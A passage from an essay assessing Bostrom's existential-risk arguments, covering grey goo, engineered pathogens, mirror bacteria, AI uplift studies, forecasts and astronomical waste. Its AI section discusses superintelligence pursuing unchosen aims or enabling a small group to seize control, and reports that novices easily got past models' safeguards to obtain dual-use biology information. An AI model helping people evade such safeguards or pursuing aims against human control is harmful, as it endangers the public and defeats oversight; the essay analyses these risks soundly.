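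The paper reached the Extropians' mailing list within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had "too often been about generalities", but he did not accept the conclusion. He complained that the two sides were mismatched, in a passage that Yudkowsky (2000) quoted with approval the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. Freitas gives the defenders a worldwide immune system that checks every cell on the planet, one of the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while giving the attackers machines less efficient than green plants. Finney thought the goo could have destroyed the world long before anyone could build the defence.

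Finney's objection undermines Freitas's step from detecting the replicators to stopping them, because a warning is useful only to people who can act on it. It does not challenge his physics. Freitas's claim that omnivorous replicators are very hard to design partly answers the objection, since a group capable only of crude work would not have them. But a rich state might have them, perhaps before anyone had a defence.

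Drexler later criticised the picture he had done so much to create. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises its message that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. A free-living replicator has to find raw materials, extract energy and carry all its own instructions, whereas a factory can be supplied with all three, and its machinery could not function anywhere else. Such factories could still make parts for more factories, so production could grow exponentially without anything that survives in the wild.

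Drexler granted that runaway replicators are physically possible, but said nobody could build them with the tools of the time and no development plan required them. He thought the alarm over grey goo had distracted from more serious matters, including strategic competition between states.

### Nanotechnology as a weapon

In 2002, Bostrom listed the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion. He ranked the accident lower because a responsible designer can prevent it by avoiding self-replication, making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, confining them to sealed environments, or ensuring that almost any mutation disables them. In the FAQ he writes that simple safeguards of this kind, which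 the Foresight Institute had described, could make the probability of grey goo almost arbitrarily small.

Designers choose whether to take any of these precautions, so none would restrain a designer who wanted to destroy the world. Bostrom had earlier worried about terrorists, and by the time of the FAQ he also worried about "a lone psychopath". Like Finney, he expects attack to be easier than defence, since a destructive replicator may be simpler to build than a global system that finds and neutralises it. This would leave a period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicators and the first effective defence.

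The ranking is reasonable, but Phoenix and Drexler's argument is also a reason to worry less about lone attackers. If industry uses factories that cannot function in the wild, a terrorist cannot steal a replicator and let it loose. He has to develop one himself, which Freitas considers a formidable project. The danger from governments falls much less, because they could use molecular factories to produce other weapons in great quantities.

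All of this depends on someone building an assembler. In 2003 Bostrom reported that well-informed people commonly guessed the first would arrive around 2018, "give or take a decade", and warned that it might take much longer. No general-purpose assembler exists in 2026. The range extends to 2028, so the guess could still prove right, but that looks unlikely.

Bostrom noted that the United States had spent more than $600 million on its national nanotechnology programme in 2002, little of it on anything directly relevant to assemblers. By 2015 the word "nanotechnology" often referred to largely unrelated work in materials science and the making of very small devices, according to notes of a conversation with Drexler published by the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015). Progress in that work is therefore weak evidence that assemblers are close.

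Bostrom listed destructive nanotechnology among the gravest risks of "the coming decades", but more than two decades have passed and no one has built the assembler on which the risk depends. Bostrom relied on Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the claim that assemblers are consistent with the laws of chemistry. The delay does not refute that claim, and assemblers could still be built.

### Mousepox, poliovirus and mirror life

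In 2002 Bostrom cited a biotechnology accident in which Australian researchers, trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice, created a form of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but Bostrom mentioned a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. He was also troubled that the research quickly appeared in the open scientific literature, because he could not see how anyone would contain dangerous findings from open research programmes.

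Bostrom chose a different example for the FAQ. In 2002, a small team at Stony Brook in New York synthesised poliovirus from scratch using its published genetic sequence, and mice they injected with it became paralysed and died. Bostrom inferred that anybody with "some basic expertise and access to a lab" will be able to make a virus once its sequence is on the internet.

The mousepox result shows how well-meant research can produce something lethal by accident. The poliovirus result is relevant to abuse, because people who know a virus's sequence may be able to obtain the virus even if every sample is locked up. However, neither result is evidence of an existential risk. Polio is an old disease with vaccines, and mousepox is harmless to humans. Even a virus that killed every person it infected would have to reach everyone to wipe out humanity.

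Bostrom's argument depends on the "doomsday virus" of his 2002 paper, which would combine a long latency with high virulence and mortality. He asks readers of the FAQ to imagine HIV as contagious as the common cold. He had used almost the same thought experiment a year earlier to illustrate naturally occurring disease. It makes the danger vivid, but neither version shows that anyone could make such a virus.

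In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. In mirror bacteria, every such molecule would be reversed, and some researchers had begun early work towards creating them. Immune systems recognise many threats by their shape, so the paper argues that they would probably miss mirror bacteria. Many of the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack mirror bacteria either.

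Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes an abstract in which scientists say they cannot rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and causing "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. They think even a mirror bacterium with fewer possible hosts could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm.

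The article had 38 authors in nine countries, according to JCVI, a genomics research institute, and they supported it with a technical report of about 300 pages. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, reports that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that the potential benefits, such as longer-lasting drugs, do not outweigh the dangers.

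Their case has limits. When they wrote, nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and they judged that the ability to do so was at least a decade away. The organism would also start at a disadvantage, because fewer nutrients would suit its reversed chemistry. The argument rests on existing experiments and general biological principles, and no one can test it directly without creating a mirror bacterium, which is what they want to prevent.

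Even so, mirror life is the nearest thing to grey goo that biologists have taken seriously, and the reasoning is much the same as Bostrom's: a self-copying organism escapes the checks that restrain other organisms because its structure is foreign to them. The important difference is that Drexler's omnivorous replicator would need an entirely new design, while a mirror bacterium would be a reversed version of bacteria that already exist and are known to work.

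The paper does not predict human extinction. But Bostrom understands risk subjectively, so on his view a mirror bacterium would pose an existential risk as long as informed people could not rule out the worst outcome. His ranking of abuse above accident is hard to apply here. Someone might release mirror bacteria deliberately, but one escape from a laboratory could be enough, and laboratory safeguards can fail.

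### How much AI helps a novice

Bostrom's remark that anybody with basic expertise and a lab could make a virus raises the question of how far information can replace skill, which researchers can partly answer. Large language models, the AI systems that answer written requests, have made this question more pressing because they can explain a procedure and, unlike a scientific paper, suggest why it failed and answer follow-up questions.

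Language models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

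That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study also had only 57 participants, who knew whether they were using AI. But the gap between the two groups of novices is large, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information with potentially dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a randomised controlled trial in a laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked without instruction for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and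 OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. The models most likely gave a modest advantage, though they may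 have given none, and the advantage was probably not enormous.

The low success rate in both groups is more relevant to Bostrom's claim than the difference between them. The participants had a laboratory, materials, internet access and up to 156 hours to work, but only nine of the 153 finished the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how someone does the work. The test was also easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers divided the work into separate tasks. However, Bostrom wrote about people with basic expertise, and most of the participants had less.

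Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI systems could do, since models, specialised biological tools and users' skills are all improving. They mention recent cases in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Help for experts matters more for existential risk than help for novices, because a novice who copies a known virus has not designed a worse one. In 2002 Bostrom listed the possible culprits as "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic", and a tyrant can employ biologists. If AI helps experts to design new organisms, it will increase what a tyrant's weapons programme could achieve, even if it never makes novices much more competent in the laboratory.

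### Artificial intelligence

Bostrom was not worried about the AI of 2003 or its near-term successors. He wrote that a serious risk would emerge only when capabilities "approach or surpass those of humans". Beyond that point, he feared both accident and abuse. People might imprudently design a superintelligence that was indifferent to human welfare, or maliciously design one that was hostile. A small group might also use the first superintelligence to take control of the future.

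He was right about 2003, but the reassurance that Humanity+ has left unchanged now covers systems he had never seen.

By his own test, the period of reassurance is ending, at least in some fields. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory problems in the experts' own specialities. In their own study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. They add that even human experts are losing the ability to judge reliably how well the models perform. This is a problem for Bostrom's remedy, which was to give a superintelligence human-friendly values, because people who cannot reliably judge a system's performance can hardly confirm that they have succeeded.

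The accident also looks different now. In Bostrom's example of the solar system turned into a calculating device, the programmers "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". Developers of language models do not write down a supergoal. They train a model on enormous amounts of text, adjust its behaviour with further training, and then test it. A careful programmer therefore has no list of goals to check for mistakes, but there is also less reason to expect the model to pursue one badly chosen aim single-mindedly. Bostrom's example has aged poorly, but it is still reasonable to worry that people might create something powerful whose aims they did not choose.

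Developers now classify their own models by how dangerous they are. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested how much its Claude 4 models helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. The models helped considerably, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety designation, AI Safety Level 3. No company had reason to do this in 2003. But such a classification is a firm's judgement about abuse, specifically biological abuse, and is not evidence that the model has aims of its own or could take control of anything.

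Most of the evidence here does not by itself show that AI poses an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. That would require reason to think that a system could gain enough power to destroy or permanently subjugate humanity, and that it might do so because of its own aims or its owners'. Expert-level performance in virology could contribute to that power. Safeguards that most novices found easy to get past make abuse easier, and would be more worrying in a more capable system. A sceptic can consistently accept all of this evidence and still doubt that superintelligence is coming.

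Some of the conditions for Bostrom's fear that a few people might take control of the future also exist already. Hong and colleagues took the best models for their trial from three companies. As long as these companies remain close rivals, none of them can easily impose its will on everyone else. But close rivalry between powerful competitors also makes an arms race unstable, so the protection against one of Bostrom's dangers makes another more likely.

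### How the ranking has changed

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and engineered pathogens fifth. The evidence since then supports a different order. The case that AI is an existential risk has strengthened the most, because machines with broad, expert-level abilities were speculation in 2003 and are now commercial products, though the decisive step to superintelligence is still a prediction. The case for biotechnology has also strengthened, because mirror life could plausibly cause a disaster on a scale that Bostrom's own examples lacked. However, the trial of novices counts against his suggestion that a published sequence and a laboratory are nearly enough to make a pathogen. The case for nanotechnology has weakened, because nobody has built an assembler and Phoenix and Drexler showed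 that a molecular manufacturing industry would not need free-living replicators.

This does not weaken the first premise, which requires only that some of the risks be existential, but it does change which kind of danger deserves the most attention. Bostrom ranked abuse above accident for nanotechnology, where a careful designer could make accidents very unlikely. Nobody yet knows how to give a similar assurance about a superintelligence, and the scientists who studied mirror bacteria were unwilling to rely on containment.

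Nanotechnology may not stay at the bottom of the list. Bostrom expected engineering AI to speed up the design of molecular machines, and thought a superintelligence could bring advanced nanotechnology sooner. If he is right, assemblers could arrive soon after machines that can design them, and the long delay since 2003 would be a poor guide to how much warning people will get.

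## Analysing risks before they materialise

Bostrom bases the FAQ's second premise, that people must analyse existential risks in advance, on how societies normally learn about danger. Ordinary disasters have happened often enough, and left enough survivors, for people to learn by trial and error which precautions work. This takes little foresight, because people can see the results of others' mistakes and act differently next time.

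Trial and error fails for existential disasters because the loss is permanent. Extinction leaves nobody to learn from the disaster, and survivors of a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery may understand exactly what went wrong and still be unable to use the lesson.

Learning from experience works better for some existential risks than for others. Doctors learn from ordinary epidemics, and Bostrom says that the measures that contain smaller outbreaks, such as monitoring, stockpiles of medicine and rehearsed quarantines, would also reduce the risk from engineered pandemics. The case for advance analysis is strongest where people might not recover from the first serious failure. A free-living replicator or a mirror bacterium might cause such a failure. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could too, since he imagines people giving the first one the wrong goal.

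### Why past survival is weak evidence

Bostrom doubts that humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years shows that the world cannot be very dangerous, since only survivors can look back. Even if life died out on the vast majority of Earth-like planets before intelligence evolved, all intelligent beings would still find that life on their own planet had survived.

Suppose that Earth-like planets are either sturdy, with a 90% chance of keeping life long enough for observers to evolve, or fragile, with a 0.1% chance, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. A visitor who picks one of these planets at random and finds observers on it should now favour the sturdy hypothesis by

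0.9 / 0.001 = 900 to 1

The inhabitants, however, would have found that their planet had survived on either hypothesis, so for them the ratio is 1 to 1 and their survival is not evidence for either one. The numbers are invented, and the last step is open to dispute, because if natural disasters were very frequent, perhaps people should expect to find themselves earlier in the history of the species, among more primitive humans. Bostrom says that this depends on which observers a person should compare themselves with, and that nobody has yet worked out the theory needed to settle the question.

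The Future of Humanity Institute still takes humanity's long survival as a sign that natural hazards pose little existential risk over the next couple of centuries. It adds that direct study of particular hazards supports this conclusion. This evidence is important because it depends much less on who survived. Astronomers can look for asteroids whether or not one has ever wiped out a planet's inhabitants. According to Bostrom, an object at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, but an object would probably have to be three to ten kilometres across to cause human extinction.

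Survival bias can also affect advance analysis. Some people have worried that a particle accelerator could create a small black hole or a dangerous form of matter. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays collide in nature at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach. But if such collisions destroyed planets, nobody would be left on those planets to notice. Objects whose destruction would have left observers alive, such as the Moon, provide better evidence. Bostrom suggests appointing a public watchdog to commission advance reviews of hazardous experiments, since existing reviews often rely on the integrity of researchers who have a personal stake in going ahead.

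A simpler reason to put little weight on the past is that humanity has never faced new technologies such as assemblers or superintelligence. Its survival so far is therefore little evidence that it would survive them.

### Rules for a machine that did not exist

Nanotechnologists tried to write safety rules before there was anything to regulate. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, which Drexler attended. The participants agreed on draft guidelines and discussed them at further meetings, and the first public version came out in June 2000, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

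Version 3.7 of the guidelines, which the Foresight Institute put online for public comment, contains one absolute rule about design: artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other rules suggest ways to achieve this or to limit the damage if it fails:

- Besides needing a substance that does not exist in nature, a device could depend on instructions broadcast from outside and have a built-in date after which it stops working.
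- A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole text. A mutant would then have no usable instructions, and replicators could not evolve.
- Replicating systems should leave audit trails, so that investigators can trace them.
- Developers should share the means of molecular manufacturing only with responsible parties who have agreed to the guidelines. Anyone could have the finished products unless they threatened global security.

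The drafters relied mainly on self-regulation. They proposed cheaper insurance for developers who could certify that they complied with the guidelines, and wanted those who refused to lose access to technology and markets. The insurance idea grew out of a suggestion by Bill Joy, who joined a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000, a month after publishing his article calling for an end to research in the field. The drafters also mentioned legal liability and criminal prosecution for misuse, but as a group they did not endorse a treaty. They feared that very restrictive rules would push research underground and leave it to the people least likely to follow any.

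The Foresight Guidelines for nanotechnology were modelled on those the US National Institutes of Health had issued for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Privately funded researchers voluntarily submitted their plans for review, and the authorities gradually relaxed the rules. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because the biologists were regulating experiments they already knew how to do and could find out which rules were too strict, while the nanotechnologists had no experiments to learn from. Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, later gave a talk, *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, in which he asked, among other things, whether the guidelines had been justified in calling self-replicating assemblers theoretically feasible.

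The drafters hoped that organisations sponsoring nanotechnology research would adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that acceptance was difficult because the guidelines openly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation of industry. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle attached them to his testimony to Congress in 1999, and another speaker referred to them at a Senate discussion in 2006. By then the guidelines were in their sixth version, and the rules had become scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

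In 2005 the institute also joined the international effort to set nanotechnology standards. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* described progress as "glacial" and reported that, three years later, the delegates still had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology".

The biggest change to the guidelines came from further analysis. From version 4 onwards, Jacobstein included a guideline based on Phoenix and Drexler's argument that molecular manufacturing does not need general-purpose replicators. The guidelines had begun as a plan for making a dangerous machine safe, and a few years later their own contributors were saying that nobody in industry needed to build it. This was a success for thinking ahead, and it took few resources. But the rules remain untested, because the technology still has not been developed. When Jacobstein presented them to an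 audience in *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, he remarked that it "has not quite happened yet".

The guidelines, like other safeguards that a designer can leave out, offer little protection against abuse. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get round most guidelines and built-in controls. Defending against one, he says, may require active monitoring and an "immune system" of protective machines, which do not exist.

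### Putting a number on the risk

If people cannot wait for disasters to happen and count them, they need another way to estimate how likely they are. Bostrom describes a direct method and an indirect one. The direct method is to list the ways in which things could go terminally wrong, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*)

This is correct if each *p* is the probability that this disaster is the one that ends humanity's prospects. If someone has estimated each risk as though the others did not exist, adding them up counts some futures more than once. Five independent risks of 10% each add up to 50%, but the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

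The arithmetic is easier than estimating the numbers that go into it. Those numbers depend on questions such as how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against replicators than to build a replicator, and whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom admits that people can only guess at the answers.

The indirect method starts from general facts rather than detailed predictions about technology. One such fact is that nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely improbable. This step, known as the Great Filter, may be behind us, for instance at the origin of life, or ahead of us, if civilisations usually destroy themselves. Bostrom thinks it would be bad news to find that life had evolved independently on another planet,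 and worse news if that life were complex, because the discovery would make it less likely that the filter is behind us.

Another indirect argument, the Doomsday argument, treats each person as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far. If there will be 200 billion in total, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two, but if there will be 200 trillion, it is one in 2,000. Being born this early would then be strong evidence that there will not be many more people. Bostrom discusses the argument but does not rely on it, because he thinks some conditions for applying it do not hold in our case.

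He also suspects that people's intuitions about the future favour whatever makes a good story. Films often show heroes defeating an invasion, but hardly ever show humanity dying out without warning. If familiarity makes a scenario seem more realistic, people will tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that would make dull stories.

In 2002 Bostrom concluded that it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He said he had no room to explain in detail how he had weighed the evidence, so readers cannot recalculate the figure. Other well-known estimates also depend heavily on judgement, and they do not all measure the same thing. In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records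 on short-range questions) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Any existential disaster | No end date |
| Bostrom, FAQ, 2003 | At least 20% | An existential disaster that comes before people can become posthuman | Until they can |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10–20%, as a typical range | Any existential disaster | This century |
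| Ord, 2020 | One in six | Existential catastrophe | The next hundred years |
| Tournament, median expert | 6% | Human extinction | By 2100 |
| Tournament, median superforecaster | 1% | Human extinction | By 2100 |

Bostrom's 2003 figure covers fewer disasters than his 2002 figure, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that he became slightly more optimistic. The later figure leaves out whimpers, for example, in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then decays.

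The length of the period also matters a great deal, because a small risk adds up over many years just as it does over many people with access to a dangerous technology. If the yearly risk were constant, Ord's one in six over a century would correspond to about 0.18% a year. The probability of disaster would then pass 20% after about 122 years and 25% after about 158. The real risk is unlikely to stay constant, but the example shows that Bostrom and Ord could give quite different percentages and still agree on the risk in any particular year.

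The experts and superforecasters disagreed, as their medians for the same question differed by a factor of six. Their estimates are lower than Ord's partly because they cover only extinction, while his also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. When the organisers asked about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians rose to 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters.

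Waiting to see what happens will not settle the dispute. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour a 1% estimate of extinction over an estimate of one in six, but only by 0.99 to 0.83, or about 1.2 to 1. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events soon answered, and it is uncertain how far that skill carries over to this one. The experts know more about the hazards, but people who choose to study a danger may already be inclined to take it seriously.

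Confident figures in either direction warrant caution. The Future of Humanity Institute warns that false prophets of doom use up people's willingness to respond, and that scientific-looking predictions can also be overconfident. It suggests the forecasts of the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome in the early 1970s as possible examples. But it also says that attending only to the smaller risks that are easy to quantify would be a mistake. Bostrom argues that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability of existential catastrophe were only about 1%. The duty to analyse these risks therefore doesn't depend on his 25% figure, though it does depend on the risk being more than a bare possibility.

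### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Nordmann (2007) argues in *If and Then* that writers on future technology often begin with a bare possibility ("if this were possible"), then drop the "if" and present a consequence that supposedly demands attention now. His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

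Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that Bostrom has moved from "we cannot be sure it is impossible" to "we should take it seriously" without offering any evidence that it is likely. Nordmann also complains that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. This is a fair criticism of much writing about assemblers, where the main evidence has always been that they would break no physical law.

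Nordmann also complains that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies already changing their lives. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the website Soft Machines, calls this a point about opportunity cost. Nordmann contrasts such speculation with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it.

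Nordmann was mainly writing about human enhancement, where his objection is stronger. One alternative he describes is to wait until a problem appears, as ethicists did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. If a society discovers that memory-enhancing implants are unfair or harmful, it can regulate them afterwards. Waiting is a poor policy when society may not recover from a first mistake, so this alternative fails in the cases that worry Bostrom most. Nordmann's demand for evidence is still reasonable, since nobody can prepare for every conceivable disaster.

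The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to him in 2008 that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of our most important ethical projects. She considered it a distraction to ask whether a scenario is speculative, because the real question is how to promote what is most valuable. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify preparing for a very unlikely event if the harm would be severe enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes the more modest case that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

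Roache is right that improbability alone does not make a subject a waste of time. But her standard leaves Nordmann more room than it may seem to. Roughly, the benefit of an hour's work on a risk is

*p* × *L* × *f*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause and *f* the fraction of the risk that the hour's work removes. Defenders of speculation usually stress *L*. Nordmann casts doubt on *p*, and his argument also gives a reason to doubt *f*, because it is hard to make a machine safer before anyone knows how it will work. The Foresight guidelines illustrate the difficulty, since their drafters spent years on controls for a kind of replicator that they later decided industry could do without.

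Events since 2007 do not clearly favour either side. Nordmann criticised people who wanted to prepare for an age of molecular manufacturing, and there is still no such industry. He also singled out Bostrom's remark about human-level AI, which now looks much more reasonable than it did then. Following Nordmann's advice would have avoided some wasted effort on nanotechnology but meant starting late on AI, while following Bostrom's 2002 ranking would have meant starting early on both, with nanotechnology first.

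The FAQ's answer to whether we should work on present problems or future ones is "We should do both." Bostrom explains that people who attended only to current problems would be unprepared for new ones. This is an incomplete reply to Nordmann, because someone with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each. It was more persuasive when almost nobody studied existential risk. In 2002 Bostrom claimed that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risk, and if that was even roughly true, a few more researchers could have moved into the field with little effect on other work. Some work also serves both purposes. Bostrom thinks that better preparation for epidemics would probably be worth the money even if there were no existential risk.

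### When the analysis helps an abuser

People who analyse a danger may make it worse. An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Two research teams created such hazards without meaning to help terrorists. One published a way of making the mousepox virus deadlier, and the other showed how to build poliovirus from its published sequence.

The same problem is worse for risk analysts, because their job is to work out how a disaster could happen. To convince a sceptic that a particular attack is possible, they may have to explain how it would work. Even reassuring findings can help an attacker. Freitas pointed out that a shortage of sulphur could slow some replicators down, which is good news for defenders, but a hostile designer could also learn from it what to improve. In Bostrom's example of a nanotechnology crisis, designs for dangerous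 replicators are already on the internet when the first assembler is built.

Accidents are generally safer to write about than deliberate abuse. Almost everyone who reads about a possible laboratory accident wants to avoid it, so wide publication does more good than harm. Some people who read about possible abuse want the disaster to happen, and one capable reader among them is enough to do damage. The distinction is imperfect, since the mousepox virus was an accident and the published account of it could still help an attacker.

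Whether to publish therefore depends on who can use the information faster. Publication is likely to help if defenders can fix a weakness quickly once they know about it, but it gives attackers a head start if attack is much easier than defence, as Finney and Bostrom both expect with nanotechnology. The number of people who need to know also matters. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted researchers everywhere to stop working towards them, which they could hardly have achieved by privately warning a few governments.

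The duty to analyse a risk cannot be a duty to publish everything one finds. This is awkward for transhumanists, whose early declaration argued for openness and whose FAQ calls for scholarly studies and greater public awareness. An analyst may have to tell the public that a weakness exists while giving the details only to those who can repair it. Some experiments are too dangerous to do, even if they would show whether the risk is real. The Foresight guidelines already recommend that developers take security measures against the unplanned spread of their designs.

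Secrecy, however, prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes in an analysis. A company or government that keeps its evidence secret may also exaggerate a danger to keep rivals out, or play one down to protect its own project. Bostrom was uneasy about letting physicists judge the safety of experiments they wanted to run, and secrecy could keep outsiders from noticing a similar conflict of interest.

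## The value of the future measured in lives

The FAQ's argument depends on humanity's long-term prospects being very valuable, but Bostrom doesn't defend that premise there. The best-known argument for it is older than the transhumanist movement. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the smaller war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

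If we count only deaths, the majority is right. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one only 80 million more. But Parfit also counts the future that survivors of the smaller war could still have. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all this possible history were a single day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far.

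This assumes that they recover. If civilisation never recovered, the smaller war would also destroy most of the future, and the gap between the two wars would shrink.

Parfit thought that two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the lost happiness. Others would care more about lost achievements in science, art and justice, which do not depend on the number of lives. Bostrom developed the utilitarian argument and quantified it.

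### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives, so every delay in settling space has a cost. To estimate that cost, he makes three assumptions:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, the resources around one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
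- A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating a person's surroundings adds little to this.

The supercluster could therefore support

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁹ lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom gives a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could contain people. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost for each second of delay.

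Either figure seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay costs only the years people spend waiting, while an existential disaster costs all the years that would have followed. Suppose that the future would last a billion years and that every year would be equally valuable. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point then gains, on average,

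0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

of that future. It would be worth delaying settlement by ten million years to achieve this. Nobody is proposing anything like that. A policy that delayed settlement by a century and reduced the risk by just one hundredth of a percentage point would gain a thousand times what it cost.

The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both sides. A total utilitarian can therefore reject all of Bostrom's claims about stars and computers and still put safety before speed, if the future is likely to be long. People alive now have more reason to hurry, because they may die waiting. The number of lives does matter when Bostrom compares existential risk with other causes. He concludes that for standard utilitarians, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce it. He thinks many other people should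 also agree that the stakes are enormous, as long as they add up the value of different lives and do not discount future ones too heavily.

Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the losses caused by delay. Later writers often use it for what humanity would lose by going extinct, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

In 2013 Bostrom estimated the number of future lives on Earth alone, leaving out space. A population of a billion lasting a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives. The Future of Humanity Institute makes the same assumptions but puts the answer at ten billion, which is a hundred times too high.

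### Thorstad's challenge

All these calculations assume that if people survive the present dangers, they will last for a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, disputes the calculations without disputing the utilitarian's values. He argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high.

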